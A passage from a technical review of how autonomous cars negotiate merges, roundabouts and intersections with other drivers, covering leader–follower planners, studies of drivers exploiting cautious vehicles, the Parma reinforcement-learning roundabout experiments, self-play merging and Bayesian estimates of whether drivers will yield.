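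Another assumption, which is harder to remove, is that the person can see the next few seconds of the car's plan. The inner optimisation computes their best response to that whole plan. Sadigh's later account in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020) calls this a leader–follower game, with the planner as leader. Real drivers see only what the car has done so far, and they may also be trying to influence it, as both drivers did in Delft.

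Scarì and colleagues tested a version of the 2016 planner against 20 people in virtual reality. Each participant drove 40 merges from the driver's seat, some in the highway lane and some on the on-ramp. The researchers told participants that another participant was always driving the other car, but the planner controlled it in half of the merges.

The planner did about as well as a person by the usual measures. There were 11 collisions (about 3%) in the conditions with the planner and three (about 1%) in those with another person. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants spent significantly more time looking at the other car when the planner was driving it, and felt safe less often at the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 participants noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently.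 One said that a car driven by the planner "didn't know what he wanted to do".

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the planner. Scarì and colleagues had to retune its reward for their simulator, and two of the three had worked on the Delft model, which takes a different approach. The headsets also showed no rear-view mirrors, so participants had to turn their heads to check on the other car, but this was also true when a person was driving that car.

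An autonomous car's influence on human drivers can also fade over repeated encounters. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), 20 people each met an autonomous car 30 times on a simulated highway and 30 times at an intersection. The car tried to slow them down on the highway and to cross ahead of them at the intersection. A leader–follower planner succeeded at first, but its influence did not last, even with random noise added to make it less predictable. Only the study's proposed method kept its influence. Drivers in a city with robotaxis would meet the same software far more than 30 times.

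### Whether drivers take advantage of a car that always yields

People who learn how an autonomous car behaves might exploit it. The economist Adam Millard-Ball argued this using a game between a driver and a pedestrian at a crossing, which Scientific American describes as a game of chicken. Each would rather go first, but the worst outcome is for both to go. If the car always yields, the pedestrian has no reason to wait.

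Whether it is worth going first depends heavily on how certain a driver is that the other car will yield. Suppose going first saves five seconds, and a crash is as bad as losing 5,000 seconds. If the other car fails to yield with probability q, going first is worth 5(1 − q) − 5,000q seconds, which is positive only if q is below about 0.1%. A driver who is unsure whether a human will yield may therefore wait. If the other car is certain to yield, q is zero and going first is always better.

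A car has to brake when it sees someone in its path, and other people know this, so developers can't solve the problem by having it occasionally refuse. The car can only discourage others from going first by acting earlier, holding its speed or taking up position while they still have time to stop. The Delft drivers also settled who went first this way.

The argument leaves out manners and the law, which restrain people even when they could get away with going first. It also assumes that drivers can recognise an autonomous car and are sure of what it will do. Experiments on whether drivers actually exploit autonomous cars have had mixed results.

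Several field studies suggest that people exploit autonomous vehicles' caution. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises an experiment by Soni and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around an autonomous vehicle. The researchers attributed this to drivers exploiting the vehicle's defensive driving. Two other studies it summarises also found that people follow autonomous vehicles more closely than human-driven ones. *How do other road users react to self-driving vehicles?*, by the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, describes research in which cyclists who had already encountered a self-driving shuttle were more positive about it but less inclined to give way to it.

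In a survey of 12,000 drivers in 11 European countries, reported by GeekWire, some also said they saw an opportunity to "bully" autonomous cars. The drivers most open to the technology tended to have a more combative view of the road. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues, which found that people were keen to exploit AI they expected to cooperate. The study's senior author, Ophelia Deroy, warned that autonomous cars will create traffic jams of their own if nobody lets them join the traffic. Her warning is a prediction, and neither the survey nor the study can show how often drivers take advantage of autonomous cars on the road.

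Scarì and colleagues cite field and simulator studies in which people followed autonomous vehicles more closely, accepted shorter gaps or felt more comfortable around them, often because they trusted the vehicles or expected them to be predictable. Pulling out in front of an autonomous vehicle therefore isn't necessarily aggressive, since the driver may be relying on it to brake.

In their own experiment, where participants didn't know that some cars were autonomous, 13 people noticed odd behaviour. Five said they took the initiative, for example by speeding up to merge ahead. Seven said they became more cautious, and some of them let the other car go first. The planner in this experiment was assertive and hard to read, so the result is weak evidence of how people would treat a car that is sure to yield. But it suggests that people don't automatically take advantage of a car that drives strangely.

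The Delft results suggest a third explanation. A cautious car slows down early and falls behind, and people tend to go first when they are ahead, whoever is in the other car. To distinguish this from exploitation, researchers need to compare how people respond to two cars that move identically when they believe only one is autonomous. Some researchers come close by hiding a human driver in a car that appears to drive itself. Others tell participants in a simulator that a person is driving a pre-programmed car.

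### How close the experiments come to real traffic

The Delft merging experiment is the least like real driving. Drivers saw both cars from above, which makes speeds easier to judge, and neither car had priority. About one trial in 35 ended in a collision, a rate too high for a real road. The cars were on average 4.5 metres apart at the merge point, a distance that a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers in less than half a second. These distances are unsuitable for an autonomous vehicle's driving policy. The finding that the car ahead usually goes first is more likely to hold on real roads, although giving one car priority could change it.

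The virtual-reality merges had a more realistic view, with a highway lane, an on-ramp and a speed limit of 80 km/h, but they still involved only two cars. In dense traffic, making room also delays everyone behind, and a driver who misses one gap can try for the next.

Newer studies have more participants or more varied situations, but many of them concern intersections. *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) used data from 85 pairs of drivers in Israel and New York, who met in virtual reality at intersections where the right of way was ambiguous. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by Yang, Chang and colleagues, compared people's experiences with a car that always tried to yield, one that never did, and one that had learned from human driving how to respond. The intersection in that study had yield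 signs, and priority went to whoever arrived first, or to the car on the right if both arrived together, according to *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026). A waiting car could therefore gain priority by arriving first, which it can't do at a roundabout where circulating traffic has priority.

For merging, *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) linked two simulators and asked both drivers afterwards how they had perceived the other's behaviour. This can reveal when one driver thought a signal was clear but the other missed it. For roundabouts, Scarì and colleagues cite a 2024 study of interactions between autonomous and human-driven vehicles, in which Ferrarotti and colleagues found that autonomous vehicles can reduce travel time and pollution.

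Field and video studies of robotaxis capture real traffic with real consequences, but researchers have little control over how an encounter begins. If a driver cuts in front of a robotaxi, a recording shows the size of the gap but not whether the driver knew the car was autonomous or would have done the same to a human driver.

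## The Parma experiments: entering a roundabout among simulated drivers that learned together

Sadigh's planner relied on a model of the human driver fitted to recorded driving. Researchers at VisLab, a self-driving company in Parma, Italy, with roots in the city's university, tried to do without such recordings. Bacchiani and colleagues filled a simulated roundabout with cars that all learned to drive at the same time, so each had to learn how the others would react to it. Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari (2020), in *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then trained another car to enter the roundabout among them. It succeeded in 98.9% of attempts, compared with 83.1% for the best of four distance rules.

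### Drivers that learn from each other

The simulated roundabout is a copy of a small single-lane roundabout in Parma with three entries. Up to six cars drove in it at once. Each car followed a fixed path and controlled only its speed, by accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, braking at 2, or doing neither.

A car earned 1 point for reaching its exit and lost 1 for crashing or running out of time. It lost 0.05 at each step in which it followed another car by less than a second, or entered within three seconds' travel of a circulating car. It also earned a small bonus for driving close to a preferred speed. The penalty for entering too close to a circulating car makes priority part of this reward, unlike the simple reward in the opening example. But both cars in a crash lose a point, whoever had priority, so a circulating car also learns to brake for one that pulls out.

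The learning algorithm was a version of A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. Its neural network has two outputs. The actor gives the probability of each action, and the critic estimates the return that the car can expect from its present situation. After a car has driven for some steps, at most 20 here, the algorithm calculates the advantage,

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(b−1)r_(b−1) + γ^b V(s_b) − V(s₀),

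where b is the number of steps, V(s₀) the critic's estimate at the start and V(s_b) its estimate at the end. If the advantage is positive, the car did better than the critic expected, and the algorithm makes its actions more probable.

Suppose the critic's estimate for a car at the entry is 0.6. The car rolls forward for 20 steps and collects no reward, but a circulating car slows down and the estimate rises to 0.9. With γ at 0.99, the value used in Parma, the advantage is 0.82 × 0.9 − 0.6, or about 0.14. The car becomes more likely to roll forward, even though it has not yet entered the roundabout.

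"Asynchronous" means that many copies of the network drive in separate simulations and send their corrections to a shared network at different times. Learning from one simulation is unstable because successive moments are very similar, whereas corrections from separate simulations vary more. In ordinary A3C, each simulation contains only one learning car. Bacchiani and colleagues put several in each roundabout so the cars could react to each other, and ran up to four roundabouts in parallel.

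They also had each car save its corrections and send them only at the end of an episode. The Parma researchers later named this variant Delayed A3C. Bacchiani's doctoral thesis, *Microscopic Traffic Simulation and Maneuver Execution with Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for the delay. The cars spend less time waiting for each other's calculations, and their policies drift further apart between updates, so together they try more kinds of behaviour.

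All the cars share one network and would normally drive alike, so Bacchiani and colleagues varied their styles by conditioning the network on two inputs, the share of its time limit a car had used and the distance left to its exit. During training, the cars learned to hurry when time was short. Afterwards, the researchers replaced the first input with a fixed value between 0 and 1. A car with a value near 1 drove as if nearly out of time, while one with a value near 0 yielded more readily. Cars with higher values drove faster on average and crashed more.

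The simulated drivers sometimes collided even when no new car was trying to enter. Bacchiani and colleagues defend this as realistic, since real drivers make mistakes too. But the simulated drivers' mistakes came from imperfect training and may be quite different from those of a person who is tired or looking at a phone.

### What the entering car observes and can do

Capasso and colleagues left the trained drivers unchanged and trained a new policy among them, again using Delayed A3C. The circulating cars could respond to the entering car but no longer learned from it, so this was not quite self-play.

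The policy receives four successive top-view images of the 50 by 50 metres around the car. Each has separate layers for the drivable road, the car's planned path, the vehicles and the stop line. Comparing the four images shows whether other cars are speeding up or slowing down. The policy also receives the car's speed, its target speed, an aggressiveness level and its own last action.

The images reach 25 metres to each side of the car, a distance that another vehicle travelling at 8 metres per second covers in about three seconds. That may be enough for a small, slow roundabout. On a larger one, a five-second gap and a ten-second gap would look the same in the images if the next car was approaching from the side.

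The policy chooses between three outputs:

- Permitted makes the car accelerate at 1 metre per second squared until it reaches its target speed.
- Not Permitted makes it brake to a stop at the line, at no more than 2 metres per second squared. If it is already past the line, it brakes at that maximum.
- Caution lets it move forward at up to about half its target speed, accelerating half as hard as under Permitted.

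Caution is the output that makes negotiation possible. Capasso and colleagues say it lets the car get a better view, or observe whether an oncoming driver is willing to let it in. A car that starts from rest under Caution moves 1 metre in the first two seconds, reaching a speed of 1 metre per second. If the circulating car has slowed by then, the policy can switch to Permitted. If not, it can switch to Not Permitted, and the car stops within another 25 centimetres.

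### What the reward encourages

The entering car's reward has more terms than the one for the simulated traffic. In the table, α is 1 minus the aggressiveness level, which took a random value between 0 and 1 in each training episode.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Entering safely | +1 |
| Running out of time | −1 |
| Crashing | −0.2 − 1.8α |
| Each step less than one second behind the car in front | −0.002α |
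| Each step cutting in within three seconds' travel of a circulating car | −0.005α |
| Switching from Permitted to Caution | −0.05 |
| Switching from Permitted to Not Permitted | −0.15 |
| Each step, for speed | +0.0045 × speed ÷ target speed |

The switching penalties apply only when the policy switches away from Permitted. It can alternate between Caution and Not Permitted without penalty, and Bacchiani expected the car to negotiate this way before committing. This makes sense if other drivers have to read the car's movements as a signal, although the Delft model suggests that repeated creeping and stopping would make them less certain.

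This reward strongly discourages running out of time but only moderately discourages crashing. At the most cautious setting, the penalty is 2 points for a crash and 1 for a time-out. Ignoring discounting and the reward's smaller terms, a car about to run out of time has a higher expected reward if it enters whenever the probability of a crash is below two-thirds. Above an aggressiveness of about 0.56, the penalty for a crash is smaller than the penalty for a time-out.

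The penalty for taking another car's priority is less clear. With the weights in the table, cutting in for one second, or ten steps, lowers the reward by at most 0.05, but driving at the target speed for that second adds back 0.045. Bacchiani's thesis prints both safety-distance weights ten times larger, as 0.02 and 0.05, so the penalty for the same second would be up to half the reward for entering safely.

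### The learned policy and the distance rule

Capasso and colleagues compared their policy with a rule that lets the car enter only if no circulating vehicle is within a set distance. They tested each version in 9,000 attempts on the roundabout used in training, with 3,000 attempts each for at most four, six and eight other cars. Their table labels fractions such as 0.456 as percentages, so this report converts them to actual percentages.

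| Policy | Entered safely | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 25 m | 45.6% | 0% | 54.4% |
| Rule, 20 m | 73.2% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| Rule, 15 m | 83.1% | 1.2% | 15.7% |
| Rule, 10 m | 78.3% | 10.0% | 11.7% |
| Learned policy | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0% |

At 15 metres, the rule crashed about as often as the learned policy but ran out of time in nearly one attempt in six. Cutting the distance to 10 metres removed only a quarter of those time-outs and produced eight times as many crashes. The rule's success rate was well below the learned policy's at every distance. The rule was safer at the two longest distances, however, and at 20 metres it crashed less than a fifth as often as the learned policy.

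Capasso and colleagues conclude from these results that negotiation is essential at a roundabout, because a rule without it leads to unnecessary waits. But the rule they tested also has flaws unrelated to negotiation. Like any fixed-distance rule, it ignores speed. As they describe it, it also treats a car that has just passed the entry like one that is approaching. On this small roundabout, it let the car enter only when the circle was empty.

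The length of the gap alone probably doesn't explain the time-outs. A car at 8 metres per second covers 25 metres in 3.1 seconds. By Adams's formula, a driver who needs a 3.1-second gap waits about two seconds on average, even with 1,080 vehicles an hour circulating. The trained traffic may have lengthened the wait, because a circulating car that slows down to let the waiting car in stays within 25 metres for longer, and the rule keeps the waiting car at the line during that time.

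The roundabout study omits two further comparisons that would help isolate the effect of negotiation. One is with a rule based on arrival times, which a competent engineer would be more likely to write than the rule tested. The other is with the same network trained among cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model and do not respond to creeping. If that policy did equally well, the advantage would come from judging gaps better rather than from negotiation.

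It is also hard to tell how much waiting the policy saved. The study reports neither the time limit nor the average wait, so a time-out rate of 54.4% cannot be converted into seconds. With a longer limit, some of those attempts would have succeeded. The limit also favours the learned policy, which lost a point in training whenever time ran out, whereas the rule does not account for time.

The circulating cars in the test were the same trained drivers that the policy had practised among. They had learned to avoid crashes, which made them forgiving of a car that pulled out in front of them. On a larger roundabout, described below, a car that always entered without regard to traffic got in safely in 67.6% of attempts, though some of those entries happened to find a gap. When Capasso and colleagues trained a third variant of the algorithm, called A2C, it settled on entering regardless of traffic.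 They call this a suboptimal solution, but it must have worked often enough for the algorithm to get stuck there.

Crashing in 1.1% of entries is far too high a crash rate for real roads, whatever the comparison shows about waiting. At that rate, a car that entered two roundabouts a day would crash about every six or seven weeks.

### Adjusting the aggressiveness

Capasso and colleagues gave the entering car a separate input for aggressiveness and tied it to the reward. A higher level reduces the penalties for crashing and for coming too close, so during training the policy learns a range of driving styles, each matched to a level.

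They then varied the level on a busy roundabout. As it rose, the car's average speed increased and its share of safe entries fell, because it crashed more often. The trend continued for levels outside the training range of 0 to 1. Bacchiani notes as a curiosity that average speed rose in a straight line above a level of about 0.6, but along a curve below it. This is close to 0.56, the level above which a crash is penalized less than a time-out, but he does not connect the two, and it may be a coincidence.

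With an adjustable level, one trained policy can suit both quiet and busy traffic. Gigaflow later used this kind of conditioning on a much larger scale. But the Parma input adjusts how much risk the car takes, so the car signals more assertively only by also taking more risk. A human driver can signal an intention to enter more clearly, for example by rolling forward earlier, without accepting a higher chance of a crash. Capasso and colleagues suggest raising the level when traffic is deadlocked and using a separate safety system to prevent collisions, much like Mobileye's proposal.

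### An unfamiliar roundabout, sensor noise and recorded traffic

Capasso and colleagues next tested the policy on a larger roundabout with a different shape and number of entries, and with up to 20 other cars. It entered safely in 91.0% of attempts, crashed in 8.5% and ran out of time in 0.3%. A policy that chose its outputs at random entered safely in 68.4%, so some of what the trained policy had learned clearly carried over. But its crash rate was nearly eight times as high as on the familiar roundabout, and nearly all its failures were crashes.

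Capasso and colleagues also tested the policy with errors like those of real sensors. They randomly altered the position, size and heading of the other vehicles, and bent the path that the entering car followed. The original policy's success rate fell from 98.9% to 89.9%, with crashes in 4.3% of attempts and time-outs in 5.8%. Further training with these errors raised the success rate to 96.7%, with crashes in 2.1% of attempts and time-outs in 1.2%.

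This robustness made the car more hesitant. When Bacchiani tested the retrained policy without sensor errors, it crashed about as often as the original policy but ran out of time in 2.4% of attempts, which the original never did. A learned policy can therefore also wait unnecessarily if it was trained on faulty sensor data.

Capasso and colleagues first compared the policy with people using video of the real roundabout. They parked a car with a camera and GPS at the stop line and recorded about 2,000 frames of traffic. Ten people watched the video and indicated when they would enter, and the researchers used their answers to define three imaginary drivers. The cautious driver entered when at least 75% of the viewers would have, the average one at 50%, and the bold one as soon as any viewer would have. With its aggressiveness set to match each driver, the policy made the same choice in 81.3%,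 84.4% and 84.5% of frames, respectively. Individual viewers agreed with each other in 80% to 95% of frames.

The policy's timing was therefore roughly human, at least for a car standing still. But the recorded drivers could not react to the policy, and the comparison counted Caution, the output meant for negotiation, as a decision to wait. Bacchiani acknowledges that this hardly tested the policy's ability to negotiate. A high match is also easier to reach if there are long stretches in which everyone would wait.

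### More roundabouts and a real car

The drop on the unfamiliar roundabout suggested that the policy had partly memorised the one it trained on. Capasso, Bacchiani and Broggi (2020), in *From Simulation to Real World Maneuver Execution using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct this by training on several roundabouts at once. In one approach they trained on five, and in another they trained on four and used the fifth only to choose the version of the policy that performed best on an unfamiliar roundabout. They also tried both approaches with added sensor errors.

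All five policies in the table were tested without a time limit on the same larger roundabout, which none had trained on. The last column compares the total time steps each policy needed with the original's total.

| Training | Entered safely | Crashed | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One roundabout (original policy) | 90.7% | 9.3% | – |
| Five roundabouts | 89.1% | 10.9% | 3% fewer |
| Five roundabouts, with sensor errors | 97.9% | 2.1% | 12% more |
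| Four roundabouts, fifth for selection | 95.2% | 4.8% | 5% more |
| Four roundabouts, fifth for selection, with sensor errors | 99.1% | 0.9% | 33% more |

Adding roundabouts alone did not help, but adding sensor errors or selecting the policy on a separate roundabout did, and the combination reduced crashes by about 90%. It also made the car slower. Some of the difference arises because crashes cut short the original policy's attempts, but even if those attempts had taken no time, the best policy would still have needed about a fifth more steps per successful entry than the original. Much of the extra safety seems to have come from waiting longer or moving more slowly, as it would with a hand-written rule.

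The best policy also transferred to a highway junction, although it had trained only on roundabouts. It merged safely in 97.0% of attempts, compared with 91.9% for the original policy, and both crashed in the rest. The circulating drivers had trained on every roundabout in the study, including the one kept for testing, so that roundabout was new only to the entering car.

Capasso and colleagues then put both policies in a real car. Errors in locating the car and detecting others made the original policy change its output so often that they judged it infeasible to test. The improved policy entered the original Parma roundabout more than 100 times in city traffic, from all three entrances, without an error.

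This is the strongest evidence from Parma that a policy trained only among simulated drivers can enter a roundabout among real ones. It is weak evidence of safety, since a policy that crashed in 0.9% of entries would still have about a 40% chance of completing 100 in a row without a crash. The roundabout was also one of the four the policy had trained on. Capasso and colleagues did not report how long the car waited, how a fixed yielding rule would have done in the same traffic, or how often other drivers slowed down for the car. Data on other drivers slowing down would have shown whether the car was negotiating or just finding gaps.

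### Intersections where every car is learning

The next study, *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Capasso, Maramotti and colleagues, 2021), trained all the cars together instead of sending an entering car into traffic that had already finished learning. It used three intersections, with up to three, four and eight cars at a time. Each car controlled its steering as well as its acceleration. The cars faced stop signs, yield signs or no sign, and the car on the right had priority where signs did not settle it.

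Each car's input image showed vehicles with priority over it in black and those that should yield to it in white, so the car did not have to work out priority itself. It lost 1 point for crashing into a black vehicle and 0.5 for crashing into a white one. The cars got through safely in 97.2% to 99.8% of attempts, depending on the intersection and sign. They ran out of time only when facing a stop sign at the largest intersection, in 1.6% of attempts there.

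This study compared the learned policy with a better rule. Under this rule, the car stopped at the line and entered if every other car, assuming it kept a constant speed, was at least a set time from crossing its path. Capasso and colleagues chose the time threshold that gave the best results without any crashes. With up to four or eight other cars, both the rule and the learned policy succeeded in more than 99% of attempts. With up to 12, the car following the rule began to run out of time, and the rule's disadvantage grew as traffic got denser.

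A rule that accounts for speed therefore did as well as the learned policy until the traffic was heavy. The learned policy's advantage in heavy traffic is unlikely to come from negotiation, because the other cars in this test followed the Intelligent Driver Model. It could have saved time by entering without stopping first, or by accepting shorter gaps than a rule that had to avoid every crash.

A separate test checked whether the cars respected priority when they all arrived at about the same time. At least one car went before another that had priority in 1.5% of episodes at the smallest intersection, 1.0% at the middle one and 13.7% at the largest. Part of the increase comes from having up to eight cars per episode, any of which could break the rule. Capasso and colleagues also attribute it to the larger space, which let cars attempt risky crossings more often. These violations do not lower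 the success rates if the other cars give way.

Finally, Capasso and colleagues placed the learned policy among vehicles recorded by drone at four German intersections. It completed more than 99% of 2,702 attempts and never ran out of time. The recorded vehicles could not react to it, so it must have been good at finding gaps that already existed. The test was easier than real traffic because the car always started from the least busy lane and the researchers left out pedestrians and cyclists. They thought the policy still needed to drive more smoothly before they could try it in a real car.

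The group's next reported trial in a real car used a policy trained without other vehicles. In *Tackling Real-World Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Maramotti, Capasso and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to steer and control speed on empty simulated roads, then tested it in a quiet neighbourhood of Parma. A real car responds to commands with a delay, and a policy trained without a realistic model of that delay sometimes needed a person to keep the car on the road. With such a model, people had to intervene only to avoid other road users. The researchers did not count these interventions as failures because training had not included other vehicles. They left intersections and training with several vehicles to future work.

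## Merging into dense highway traffic: learning which drivers will give way

Unlike a car waiting to enter a roundabout, a car joining a highway has to merge before the on-ramp ends. In a traffic jam there may be no gap to wait for. If cars 4 metres long move at 5 metres per second with 2 metres between them, one passes every 1.2 seconds, and a car that requires any of the critical gaps discussed so far will stay on the ramp until the jam clears. It can merge only if a driver in the target lane makes room, so it has to learn which drivers will do so.

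### Training against a growing set of opponents

In *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play*, Tang (2020) of Apple simulated a merge where two roads join and then split again. Within a short distance, some cars on the left have to move right and most cars on the right have to move left. The learning car shared the road with up to ten others and controlled its own steering, acceleration and indicators.

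The first opponents were scripted. They followed the Intelligent Driver Model within their lane and changed lanes only when the gap beside them was large enough. Tang varied their speeds and accelerations so that they did not all drive alike, then trained the policy in three stages:

- In stage 1, all the other cars were scripted.
- In stage 2, 30% were scripted, the stage 1 policy drove 30%, and the policy in training drove the other 40%.
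- In stage 3, 10% were scripted, the stage 1 policy drove 20%, the stage 2 policy drove 30%, and the policy in training drove 40%.

The older opponents stay in training because a policy that meets only one kind of driver adapts to that driver's habits. If the scripted cars always yield to a merging car, for example, the policy learns to be extremely aggressive, which is dangerous among drivers who don't always yield.

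The table gives the share of attempts in which a car reached its destination and, in brackets, the share that ended in a collision. Tang ran 250 attempts for each figure.

| Policy | All others scripted | Half scripted, half stage 1 | Stage 3 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted rules | 62.8% (0.8%) | – | – |
| After stage 1 | 94.8% (4.0%) | 77.2% (12.4%) | – |
| After stage 2 | 96.0% (3.6%) | 91.2% (4.4%) | – |
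| After stage 3 | 93.2% (6.0%) | 94.8% (4.8%) | 98.2% (1.4%) |

Tang summarises this as an improvement from 63% to over 98%, but the two figures were measured in different traffic. Among scripted cars only, the final policy succeeded in 93.2% of attempts, slightly less often than the policy that had never trained by self-play. In that traffic, the learned policies also crashed more often than the scripted rules, with 9 to 15 collisions in 250 attempts compared with two. The scripted cars' main failing was that 36% of them neither crashed nor reached their destination.

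The middle column shows the benefit of self-play. The stage 1 policy crashed in one of every eight attempts when half of the other cars drove as it did, and the later policies did much better. The 98.2% is harder to interpret because the policy itself drove 40% of the other cars in that test and only 10% were scripted. Tang noticed that scripted cars caused most of the collisions between scripted and learned cars, so traffic with fewer scripted cars is safer for any policy.

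More training does not always improve a merging controller. *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined highway ramps where each car in the traffic lane held its speed, accelerated at random or followed a learned policy that reacted to other cars. The merging controller performed best partway through training, then got worse and eventually settled on always accelerating or always braking as hard as it could. The researchers had to test saved copies of the controller to find the best one.

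### How yielding and turn signals came to be used

Tang's reward gave a car 100 points for reaching its destination and subtracted 500 for a collision, with no term for yielding. Suppose that pushing in beside another merging car causes a collision 10% of the time and otherwise succeeds. Its expected reward is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 points, compared with nearly 100 for letting the other car go first and merging safely behind it. Among scripted cars that always brake, pushing in carries little risk, so the policy has no reason to yield. Yielding earns a higher reward once the traffic includes copies of the policy that also push in.

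In one of Tang's examples, the trained car brakes suddenly to let a very aggressive scripted car through. In another, a second car is heading for the same space, and the trained car accelerates past it and then merges.

The policy lost 0.1 points for each time step its indicator was on, so that it would not signal all the time. At ten steps per second, signalling for three seconds loses about 3 points. That is worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching the destination by more than three percentage points, or if it turns a collision into a success in more than one of every 200 attempts.

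A signal can have this effect only if other cars respond to it. Each learning car observed the indicators of its eight nearest neighbours. The scripted cars signalled too, so the policy could learn what usually follows a signal before it drove among copies of itself. In one example, the trained car signals, waits for the car beside it to accelerate, and then merges.

Tang doesn't report how often other cars made room in response, or how well the policy does without indicators. The small penalty suggests that signalling brought some benefit, but the policy may not yet have learned to stop signalling.

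### Edging into the lane until someone yields

Scripted lane changes work even less well in bumper-to-bumper traffic. In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) simulated a car that had to change lanes before a dead end 5 to 40 metres ahead. The main tests had 60 other cars on the road, with 0.5 to 3 metres between them. Cars that followed standard lane-change rules rarely started to move over.

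The learned policy repeatedly probed the target lane, edging towards it until it found a safe space. This worked because each simulated driver watched a strip about as wide as their own lane. Once another car entered that strip, the driver decided every 0.2 seconds whether to slow down, with a fixed probability that varied between drivers. A merging car therefore gets no response until it puts a corner over the line, after which the driver behind has five chances a second to yield. Even a driver with only a 20% chance of slowing at each step has a 67% chance of slowing at least once within a second.

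A real driver who has just refused to let a car in will probably refuse again a fifth of a second later, so persistence may work better in this simulation than on a road.

Saxena and colleagues compared the policy with two model-predictive controllers, which, like Sadigh's planner, replan after every step. One assumed the other cars would keep their current speed. It drove aggressively and crashed if it checked only the start of its planned path for collisions, and it froze if it checked too far ahead. The other controller used a neural network to predict how nearby cars would move.

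The table shows success rates and average merging times in traffic where half of the other cars kept stopping and starting. For the constant-speed controller, it shows the results of the better of two versions.

| Other drivers | Probing policy | Constant-speed controller | Controller with learned predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 85.5%, 16.4 s | 26.0%, 14.7 s | 99%, 24.0 s |
| Mixed | 87.0%, 18.0 s | 21.6%, 8.4 s | 97%, 25.8 s |
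| Aggressive | 80.0%, 18.0 s | 20.6%, 8.7 s | 81%, 29.3 s |

The times cover only successful attempts, so the constant-speed controller's 8.4 seconds applies only to the one in five attempts in which it merged. The controller with learned predictions succeeded more often than the probing policy but took roughly 8 to 11 seconds longer. Its test was also easier, because it only had to enter the lane, while the policy had to stay there for five seconds without a failure.

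Probing therefore saved time, though its effect on safety is unclear. The policy failed in 13% to 20% of these attempts, but Saxena and colleagues count collisions together with time-outs, leaving the road and running out of room. They acknowledge that the policy is not guaranteed to avoid collisions, and suggest adding a system that checks each action before the car carries it out.

### Estimating whether a driver will yield

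The probing policy has no explicit record of which drivers seem willing to yield. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) can include one. It describes a decision problem by its possible states, actions and rewards, how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and how likely each observation is in each state. The car can't see the whole state, so it chooses its actions using a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state.

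Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, describe merging this way. The hidden part of the state is each driver's cooperation level c, between 0 and 1. A driver on the main road makes room if

merging car's time to the merge point < c × driver's own time to the merge point.

A driver who is six seconds away and has a c of 0.5 makes room only for a car that will arrive in less than three seconds. A driver with a c of 0 ignores the merging car until it has passed the merge point.

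The merging car treats each driver as either yielding or not, and updates its belief with Bayes's rule. If b is the current probability that the driver yields, the probability after a new observation is

P(observation | yields) × b / [P(observation | yields) × b + P(observation | doesn't yield) × (1 − b)].

For example, suppose half of all drivers yield, so b starts at 0.5. In any half-second, a yielding driver brakes with probability 0.7. Other drivers brake with probability 0.2, perhaps because the car ahead has slowed.

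If the driver brakes, the new belief is 0.7 × 0.5 / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.78. If they brake again in the next half-second, it rises to 0.92. If the driver instead holds their speed at first, the belief falls to 0.27, because the probability of holding speed is 0.3 for a yielding driver and 0.8 for the others.

This calculation assumes that each observation is separate evidence. If a camera takes ten pictures of a driver braking once, a program that counts each picture separately could wrongly calculate a near-100% probability that the driver is yielding. Bouton and colleagues had a related problem. Their simulated drivers were so predictable that one observation would have been enough to tell whether a driver would yield, so they made the belief update allow for random errors of about 1 metre in position and 1 metre per second in speed.

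### From a belief to a decision

Suppose that the car loses 5 seconds if it gives up on this driver and waits for the next one. If it moves in front of a driver who doesn't yield, it loses the equivalent of 50 seconds, because it has to brake hard, back out and start again. If its belief that the driver will yield is b, the average loss from moving in is 50 × (1 − b) seconds, which is less than 5 only if b is above 0.9. The average loss is 25 seconds at the start, 11 after the driver has braked once and 3.8 after they have braked twice. The car should therefore wait until the driver has braked twice before moving in.

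After the first half-second, the car can also watch for another. There is a 59% chance that the driver will brake again, in which case moving in carries a penalty of 3.8. Otherwise the car gives up, with a penalty of 5. The average penalty for watching, including the extra half-second, is 4.8, slightly less than for giving up at once.

If the car couldn't back out, a driver who didn't yield might hit it. With a penalty of 5,000 for that, the car's belief that the driver will yield would have to be above 0.999, and the car would need to see the driver brake six times in a row.

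Edging in limits the harm from a mistake, as long as the car can still pull back. It can also make the driver's response more informative, since a driver who hasn't noticed the car has no reason to brake for it. Suppose a yielding driver brakes with probability 0.9 once the car's nose is over the line, while other drivers still brake with probability 0.2. The car's estimate of the probability that the driver is a yielding one then rises from 0.5 to 0.82 if the driver brakes, and falls to 0.11 if they don't.

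*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that probes in this way without a separate reward for gaining information. The planner considers many possible movements of the car, and a learned traffic model generates several ways the surrounding drivers might respond to each one. It favours movements with a low average penalty across these responses. Uncertainty about the other drivers raises the expected penalty, so the planner tends to favour movements that make those drivers' intentions clearer.

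Mustafa and colleagues warn that leader–follower planners, like Sadigh's, can become too aggressive because they expect others to give way. In simulation, their own planner was safer and more efficient than planners that predict first and plan afterwards.

### What the estimate was worth in simulation

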